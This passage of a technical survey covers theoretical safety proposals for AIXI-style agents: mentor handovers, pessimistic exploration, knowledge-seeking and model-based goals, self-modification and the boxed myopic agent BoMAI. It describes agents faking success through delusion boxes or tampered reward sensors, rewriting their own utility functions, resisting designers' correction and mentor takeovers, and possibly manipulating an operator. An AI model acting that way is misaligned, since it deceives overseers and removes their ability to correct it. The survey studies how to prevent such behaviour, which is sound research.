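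Since V* is computed from the current history, the standard does not penalize any past mistake. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting even this lenient standard is usually fatal. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption). Then, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, for any event E, with probability 1, E either happens or becomes inaccessible.

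E stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause E with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise, E is inaccessible. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent must therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. A railing along a cliff wouldn't make the fall inaccessible if the agent could still climb over it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because in the real world this would mean a great loss of ability.

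The proof uses hypothetical environments in which a dangerous action eventually brings maximum reward forever. Suppose a machine kills the agent 1% of the time, and the agent stops using it after 50 uses. Now consider a second environment that is identical until the 51st use, which brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent has received the same percepts in both, so it stops in both. In the second environment, using the machine once more would always give it a value of 1, but its own value stays below that by some margin. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, because the definition requires its value to approach the optimum in every computable environment. The same argument works for any other number of uses, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop using the machine. Its chance of surviving 100 uses is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.004%.

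Cohen and colleagues call the first part of the argument the "Try Everything" lemma and extend it to plans of any length. A similar theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only if the dangerous situation takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

AIXI would give that second environment very little weight and could stop using the machine, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to take it seriously however improbable it is. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". As a child, one of them wondered whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough, and was bothered that there was no way to find out.

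The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this might be so far off that a discounting agent has no reason to care. The No Heaven assumption also fails for an agent with a reliable delusion box, which lets the agent give itself a reward of 1 forever. Such an agent could in principle stop exploring, but according to Cohen and colleagues, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything, whether or not they have access to a heaven.

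### Letting a mentor explore

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, or by giving it enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones. They can also let it ask someone who has that knowledge. Kosoy (2019) argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that for any task a person can do, the knowledge already exists, but is often too complex or intuitive to write down, so it may be easier for the person to take over when the agent is unsure.

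Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which maximises expected reward but leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of a handover goes to 0 and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested an approximate version in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and received more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

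This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still die while trying to earn reward. If it wrongly believes a shortcut across an unfamiliar cliff is safe, it will take the shortcut without asking the mentor.

### Pessimism about anything new

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is also protected against this second danger. It judges each policy by its worst case among the most probable hypotheses, using enough of them to cover a share β of its belief. It asks the mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of 0, or when the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly drawn pair of hypotheses about the world and the mentor.

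Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent also comes to perform at least as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action within certain limits of time and memory. If E has never happened, then the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)).

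Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment μ. The constant c compares this with the weight of a second environment, which is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, the agent's observations cannot distinguish the two environments. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the second environment among those it considers, and any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The dogmatic prior uses the same kind of hell, but here it protects the agent. The agent treats every unprecedented event as potentially disastrous, but the mentor can still show it that a particular one is harmless.

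The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose μ has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰ and c is 2⁻¹⁰. To keep the probability of a violation below 1%, the agent must consider hypotheses that together hold all but about one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with more weight on the true environment. If that weight were close to 1, the agent could leave out about one part in 100,000.

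The performance result assumes only that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible. The safety result is useful only if the mentor would never cause the event in question, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise or describe the danger. A person may never perform some complicated fatal sequence of actions simply because nobody would think of it, and the agent would then avoid it too.

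*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect by changing the range of rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a large negative reward, −L. An agent used to rewards near 1 therefore risks a great deal by trying anything new, for little possible gain. It hands control to a mentor whenever its best policy has a value of −1 or less. It also does so at random times, less and less often, to learn. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger a handover.

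This guarantee doesn't depend on chance. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause E. Each extra bit in that program doubles the required L. The upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. This bound is about 1.4 million steps when L = 999, γ = 0.99 and the true environment has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰.

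Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant that connects this caution to missing probability. Its hypotheses contain only rewards from 0 to 1, but the agent values missing probability at −L, which is a case of the Choquet integral. This agent treats a program's failure to produce output as a catastrophe, while an agent that values missing probability at 0 could treat it as a mild loss.

Neither agent can tell good novelty from bad. If a task requires something the mentor has never done and can't do, the agent may never do it either. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. For example, Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin and heads gives more reward, their agent will choose heads more than half the time. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor that lacks its restrictions and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

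### Learning the best policy from a mediocre adviser

Kosoy proves a stronger performance result in a much simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The agent's total reward, measured from the start, comes close to that of the best possible policy, so an early fatal mistake counts against it in full.

Kosoy requires the adviser to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes a long-term optimal action with probability above ε. An adviser that meets this condition for ε = 0.05 could be very inefficient. In a world without traps, an adviser that chose uniformly at random among fewer than 20 actions would qualify.

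Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the adviser's behaviour. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but takes an action only if every hypothesis still under consideration gives the adviser some chance of taking it. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. The agent thus learns from the adviser which actions are safe, and from the rewards which of those are best. A small risk remains because the agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and one of these could be true.

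With suitable settings, the guaranteed limit on lost reward per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Making the agent's horizon 16 times as long halves this limit and roughly doubles the number of times it may need the adviser. That is little extra help for near-optimal behaviour, but the assumption about the adviser is demanding. An adviser that avoids every trap but never takes the best action wouldn't qualify, and the agent might never learn that the best action was safe.

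Kosoy's method also relies on returning to the same states, which a robot in the real world hardly ever does. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but assume that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones. For example, what a doctor advises for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually hold for a 3.1 mm spot. Before taking an action, their agent checks whether the mentor has advised that action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. It eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to 0. This can take a long time if situations differ in many ways. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound on questions over a million steps is about 32,000 if describing a situation takes one number, and about 530,000 if it takes ten.

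Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A perfectly safe mentor would therefore not be enough if its policy followed no learnable pattern.

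The mentor may also have to take over in a situation it would never have got into itself. A climber who always turns back before dark may have no safe move for a robot that asks for help halfway up a cliff at night. Kosoy's definition excludes this by requiring the adviser to be safe in every state. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee covers only events that the agent's policy causes first, so it does not rule out a fatal fall while the mentor is in control. They leave open how feasible it is to find mentors that stay safe after other policies have acted.

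## What kind of goal would keep a mortal agent at its task?

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, summarises Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI system will protect itself because it can't achieve its goal if it is damaged. A robot courier whose only goal is to deliver a parcel will look before it crosses a road. If the crossing carries a 1% risk of death and a footbridge carries 0.1%, it will take the footbridge. But if the crossing is the only route, it will cross. Once it has delivered the parcel, it has no further reason to survive.

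A survival agent would never leave the depot. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box ends up in much the same position, because it can set its reward to the maximum whatever happens to the parcel, and its code is the only thing it can still lose. The problem is that survival has become the only thing that affects its choices.

A better goal has to keep the agent working at its task even when the agent could fake success, and let the agent accept death when dying would serve the task better.

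### An agent that wants to learn

Ring and Orseau find that only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined starting weight of all the environments that fit the history h. The agent counts this utility only at a single step, a fixed number of steps ahead. To raise it, the agent has to rule out environments. If four candidates with a weight of ¼ each are left, an experiment that gives the same percept in all four leaves the utility at −1, while one that eliminates two of them raises it to −½.

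Faked percepts eliminate very little, because the agent wrote the program that produces them and they fit every environment that contains a box. In the earlier example, those environments had a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the true environment had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. ρ(h) can't fall below 2⁻²⁰ however long the agent fakes its percepts, but real percepts can lower it towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This is the argument for Statement 4, that the agent will not use the box consistently. The agent might still use the box occasionally, for instance to learn how the box works. Statement 4 applies to an agent that plans with the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way.

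The knowledge-seeking agent will defend itself if the world can overwrite its code, because it needs its intelligence to choose good experiments. Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death, but they state in Statement 7 that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. If this agent receives only a predictable 0 after losing its code, it can be surprised only while its code is intact, but intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise. (They attach these two reasons to the wrong halves of their equivalence, but the reasoning holds.) A survival agent could fully achieve its goal in a sealed room where nothing ever changes, but this agent would find nothing there to surprise it.

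If death means a missing percept, an agent with the utility −ρ(h) would prefer to die, because all the values of −ρ(h) are negative and a history that ends early adds 0. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses 1 − ρ(h) instead, which makes death the worst outcome. But once ρ(h) falls to 2⁻²⁰, further learning can add less than a millionth to this utility, so the agent would refuse any experiment with a risk of death above about one in a million. An agent that had already learned a lot would therefore behave almost like a survival agent. Neither problem arises in Ring and Orseau's own model, where percepts continue after the agent's code is gone.

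Orseau's later formal work, from 2014, measures knowledge on a logarithmic scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines this "entropy-seeking" agent as one that maximises the expected value of −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that its mixture gives to the percepts. Lowering ξ from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is then worth 980 bits, so an agent that already knows a lot still has plenty to gain. But it may gain more by dying. For example, a space probe that plans 100 steps ahead might be able to learn 1 bit per step in a safe orbit, or 50 bits per step during a three-step dive that destroys it. The probe would choose the dive, which yields 150 bits, over the orbit, which yields 100.

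Noise can distract the entropy-seeking agent. A fair coin gives it 1 bit of surprise on every toss, forever, although the tosses teach it nothing. An experiment that decides between two equally likely theories gives it 1 bit only once. The "information-seeking" agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed in 2013 avoids this problem by counting only the expected change in its beliefs, which is zero for a coin it already knows to be fair. If the environment is deterministic, the two agents have the same utility.

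Missing probability can mislead the entropy-seeking agent too, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows with a two-environment example. In a similar example, two worlds are equally likely. Action α gives a different percept in each world, but with a probability of only 1/16. Action β gives the same percept in both, with a probability of ½. In the mixture, each of α's percepts has a probability of 1/32 and a surprise of 5 bits, so α scores 2 × 5/32, or about 0.31. β's percept has a surprise of 1 bit, so β scores ½ × 1, or 0.5. The agent therefore chooses β, even though β's percept gives no information about which world it is in. That percept is surprising only because half of β's probability is missing.

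In deterministic computable environments, both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal by their own measure of value, because exploring is their whole task.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. One objection is that nobody chose its goal. If it ran a hospital, it might learn more from untreated illnesses than from treated ones, and its utility function would not penalize leaving them untreated. The agent meets both conditions for only one task, learning, and there is no way to give it another.

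### Goals about the world instead of the percepts

A designer who wants a particular task done could define the goal over the state of the world. The agent can't observe that state directly, but it can estimate it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer the most probable model q of its environment from its history of actions and percepts, and then calculate utility from that model:

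u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The sum runs over the possible histories z of the model's internal states, including those the agent never sees. If utility is 1 when a patient is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the model gives health a probability of 0.9, the expected utility is 0.9. Painting a healthy patient onto the camera image would not improve this estimate, because the model includes the agent's actions and so accounts for where the picture came from. It would make the estimate worse by hiding the real patient.

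Hibbard illustrates this with two small environments. In one, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. An agent that observes the variable is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875, while an agent that overwrites its own observations can only guess and averages 0.5. In the other environment, the agent must match a variable it never observes directly, and Hibbard proves that it will not alter its observations (Proposition 3).

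In these examples, the agent's actions don't influence the variables it is trying to match, so the examples show that it will keep looking at the world but not that it will do any work there. It also looks only because it needs information. If it had perfectly learned a deterministic environment, it would have no reason to avoid faked percepts, as Hibbard points out, although it would have nothing to gain from them either.

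An agent can still cheat when its utility function is defined over states of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, and the utility function scores each state by the reward those sensors report. An agent that maximises this function will tamper with the sensors. Everitt and Hutter prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the utility doesn't depend on the part of the state that describes the tampering, and that it stays small if the dependence is small.

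A model-based goal can also give value to what happens after the agent's death. If utility depends on the patient's health, time steps in which the patient stays healthy after the agent is destroyed can still count toward the agent's total utility. This works only if the agent's model of the future continues past its death, as it does when death is modeled as a death-state. If death is modeled as a missing percept, the calculation stops there and leaves out the patient's later health.

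The hard part is stating the goal, because designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe what they care about and hope the description will match something in the model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 "when John Smith is healthy", and the description of Smith might include a name, an address and photographs. Designers can supply the whole model in advance for chess. They know enough about the physical world to write descriptions, but a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based goal.

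In a later paper, Hibbard tries to avoid listing such goals by letting people supply them. The agent simulates humans inside its model to estimate how they would value a possible future. This gives the agent another way to cheat, by making people easier to please, so Hibbard compares how people would rate the same events before and after an action. An action that raised their rating of an unchanged future from 0.4 to 0.9 would get a value of 0. The rule would presumably also penalise an agent for teaching someone to enjoy music. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would prevent the corruption of human values, because the agent applies it to past actions and has to generalise to future ones.

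### Will the agent keep its goal?

A good goal does little good if the agent replaces it with an easier one. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter study an agent that can rewrite its own utility function or policy at any step. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move and give itself a utility function that always returns 1.

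Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's response depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games now but would win only 5% after the change, because its moves would no longer matter to it.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of staying as it is | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
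| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will play as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident, just as it might damage its own circuits. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, but not to pursue a different goal. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

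The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and evaluates the future by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues remark that an agent that foresees how it will behave but evaluates the future by its future utility function would also give itself a utility of 1. The "only if" part is weaker for the ignorant agent, which could modify itself badly but has no incentive to.

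They warn that a hedonistic agent may turn into a survival agent, which cares only about staying alive to enjoy its altered utility, or might instead become indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which will happen. The answer seems to depend on how death is defined. If death is a missing percept, a utility of 1 per step adds up to 1 − D, where D is the discounted share of the future for which the agent expects to be dead, so the agent cares only about survival. If death is a state with percepts of its own, the altered function also returns 1 there, so the agent has no reason to prefer life.

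The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that the environment can't rewrite the agent. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent won't alter its utility function, but if that function scores reported wins, the agent may still alter the reports.

Keeping a goal is also a drawback if the goal is wrong, since a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it may remove its own ability to learn so that it keeps pursuing what it wants now. It may also remove built-in exploration when exploring lowers its expected utility. It might likewise resist a mentor who takes over at random times.

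### Reward as evidence

Rewards are much easier to provide than a description of the goal, and designers can use them without understanding the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning to keep these advantages. Their agent assumes there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

This change alone achieves nothing, because maximising expected utility is still the same as maximising reward. After seeing a reward r in some state, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to that state, so its expected utility is r.

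Everitt and Hutter use chess to show how the agent would cheat by choosing evidence that supports the goal that is easier to satisfy. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. One candidate utility function, with a probability of ⅔, scores a neutral position at 0 and a loss at −1. The other, with a probability of ⅓, scores them at 0 and +1. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1.

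A constraint on actions prevents this. The agent can predict its reward in a given state from its model of the world, which includes its sensors, or from its beliefs about the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every state the action might lead to. In the example, the altered sensor is certain to report 1 according to the world model, but the agent's beliefs about utility give a reward of 1 in a lost game a probability of only ⅓, so the constraint rules the plan out. Losing with the sensor intact is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

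Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent ranks actions by its present beliefs about utility, and the expected reward signal has no effect on the ranking. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually receives. In their analogy, seeing milk in the fridge should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. The constraint allows some tampering, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in a position that every candidate function scores at 0, but the agent gains nothing by it.

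They also tested the agent in a toy model with 20 states (five situations times four sensor conditions), rewards from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from its allowed actions, which left the sensor untouched under most settings.

The designers have to make the agent's two predictions agree wherever the sensor is sound, but they don't have to list which actions count as cheating. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the predictions on a few states known to be free of tampering, and two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model. It is an open question whether this would work for a rich set of utility functions. The set might also include a function that scores the reported reward itself. No evidence could count against that function, and an agent that gave it enough weight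 would go back to tampering.

The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, which is its main limitation for a mortal agent. With no later steps, the agent has nothing to survive for, so the model can't show whether the agent would accept death for the sake of its task.

### Giving value to a life that has ended

Wyeth and Hutter's general version of AIXI replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, which may be infinite or end after finitely many steps. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, taking into account that the interaction may end. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this framework includes Orseau's and Hibbard's utility functions as special cases.

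A designer can therefore let a finished task keep its value after the agent's death. For example, suppose a robot in a flooding tunnel discounts its rewards with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. It can pump water forever, which limits the damage and gives a reward of 0.6 per step. Or it can end the flood for good by closing a valve, but the tunnel will collapse on it just after it sees the valve close and receives a reward of 1.

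| What the agent adds up | Keep pumping | Close the valve and die |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards received while alive | 0.6 | ½ × 1 = 0.5 |
| State of the tunnel at every step, before and after death | 0.6 | ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 |

The agent that sums its rewards keeps pumping, because it would lose half of its possible reward by dying. The other agent closes the valve, because its utility function gives full credit for every remaining step to a history that ends with the valve closed.

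This agent still has a reason to avoid dying before its task is done. Suppose that the robot might also die on the way to the valve, in which case the flood isn't stopped and the utility is 0. If the probability of dying too early is q, the attempt is worth 1 − q, so the robot will try if q is below 40%. It would also choose a safer path if there were one. A fixed death reward could not produce this behaviour, because the reward would be the same whether or not the valve was closed. The Choquet value wouldn't produce it either, because it would be calculated as if the valve reopened after the last percept.

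However, the agent can value a sacrifice only if it receives evidence of success before it dies. A history consists of complete pairs of actions and percepts. If the tunnel collapsed before the robot saw the valve close, the recorded history would end one step earlier, with the valve still open and no trace of the final action. A robot that died closing the valve would then have the same history, and so the same utility, as one that died by walking into the water. If the designers gave credit for that history, the robot could earn the credit without touching the valve.

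That evidence can be fake. A robot with a delusion box could show itself a closed valve and get a utility of 1 without going near the flood. It would fail at its task, but it wouldn't become a survival agent, because its utility would stay at 1 even if it died at the next step. Utility can depend on actions as well as percepts, so the designers could assign no utility after any action that rewrites percepts, but they would have to know in advance which actions do that. They wouldn't need to know this if they defined the goal over the modelled state of the valve, as Hibbard proposes, but they would again have to describe a valve to an agent that hasn't yet learned what one is.

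### An agent with nothing to gain after today

Another approach limits how far ahead the goal extends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives rewards. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

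BoMAI can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so BoMAI would gain nothing by taking over the world or protecting itself from later events. An agent like this would give the same answers whether or not someone planned to erase it after the episode.

The agent does have a reason to keep the present episode going. If it expects a reward of 0.8 per step and the operator leaves with 40 steps to go, it loses 32 in expected reward. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the agent might threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards. They argue that such a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

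The agent's beliefs could still make this design fail. As with the magic box and the camera, BoMAI could hypothesise that its real reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell, not the number the operator gives. It might then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the cell.

Cohen and colleagues try to make the agent favour the harmless hypothesis by giving less starting weight to world-models that use more memory during an episode. Each model has a limited number of memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model with ℓ cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. The room has only finitely many states, so a model of the room needs limited memory. A model that also tracks how the agent's actions affect the outside world should need more. With β = ½, 40 extra cells reduce a model's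 weight by a factor of about a trillion, other things being equal.

They call a model benign if its reward doesn't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. Their main safety result, Theorem 5, is that the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. There is modest support for this assumption: among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. However, a stricter penalty also lowers the weight of the true model, so the agent may need more evidence before preferring it to smaller, cruder ones.

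Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, but its mentor takes over for whole episodes at a time. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But the reward depends on the operator's judgement, so an agent asked to solve a problem has an incentive to give a convincing solution, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think this can be safely corrected by trial and error, as long as the agent has no goals outside the room.

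The safety result has two gaps. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so this assumption, rather than the agent's goal, excludes a delusion box inside the room. It also doesn't establish how long the agent takes to settle on benign models. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about the period before the agent does so. The main one is that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

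A short horizon also limits what an agent will work toward. BoMAI could propose a cancer treatment if the operator can judge the proposal before leaving the room, but its reward would not depend on how the patients were doing a year later. BoMAI is indifferent to its own death because its objective covers nothing beyond the episode, whereas the utility-based robot's objective can include whether a tunnel stays dry long after the robot's death.

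| Proposal | Does it keep working when it could fake success? | Does it accept death when that serves the task? | Main unsolved difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent | Yes, though its only task is learning and noise can distract some versions | Yes, if it learns more by dying than by staying alive | Giving it a task that somebody chose |
| Hibbard's model-based utility | Yes, if the goal doesn't refer to the reward signal and the agent still needs to observe | Yes, if its model continues past its death | Describing the goal before the agent has learned its model |
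| The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues | It keeps its original goal but may fake the percepts that the goal refers to | Depends on the original goal | Getting the first goal right, because it resists correction |
| Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning | Yes, in a model with one action and one reward | The model has no later steps in which to survive | Extending it to many steps and finding beliefs about utility that match the world model |
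| Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI | Only if its utility function can recognise faked percepts | Yes, if evidence of success arrives before the end | Writing a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts |
| BoMAI, from Cohen and colleagues | Eventually, for schemes outside the room; the design assumes there is no tampering inside | Indifferent after the episode, but avoids an early end | Safety before the limit, and tasks too long for one episode |
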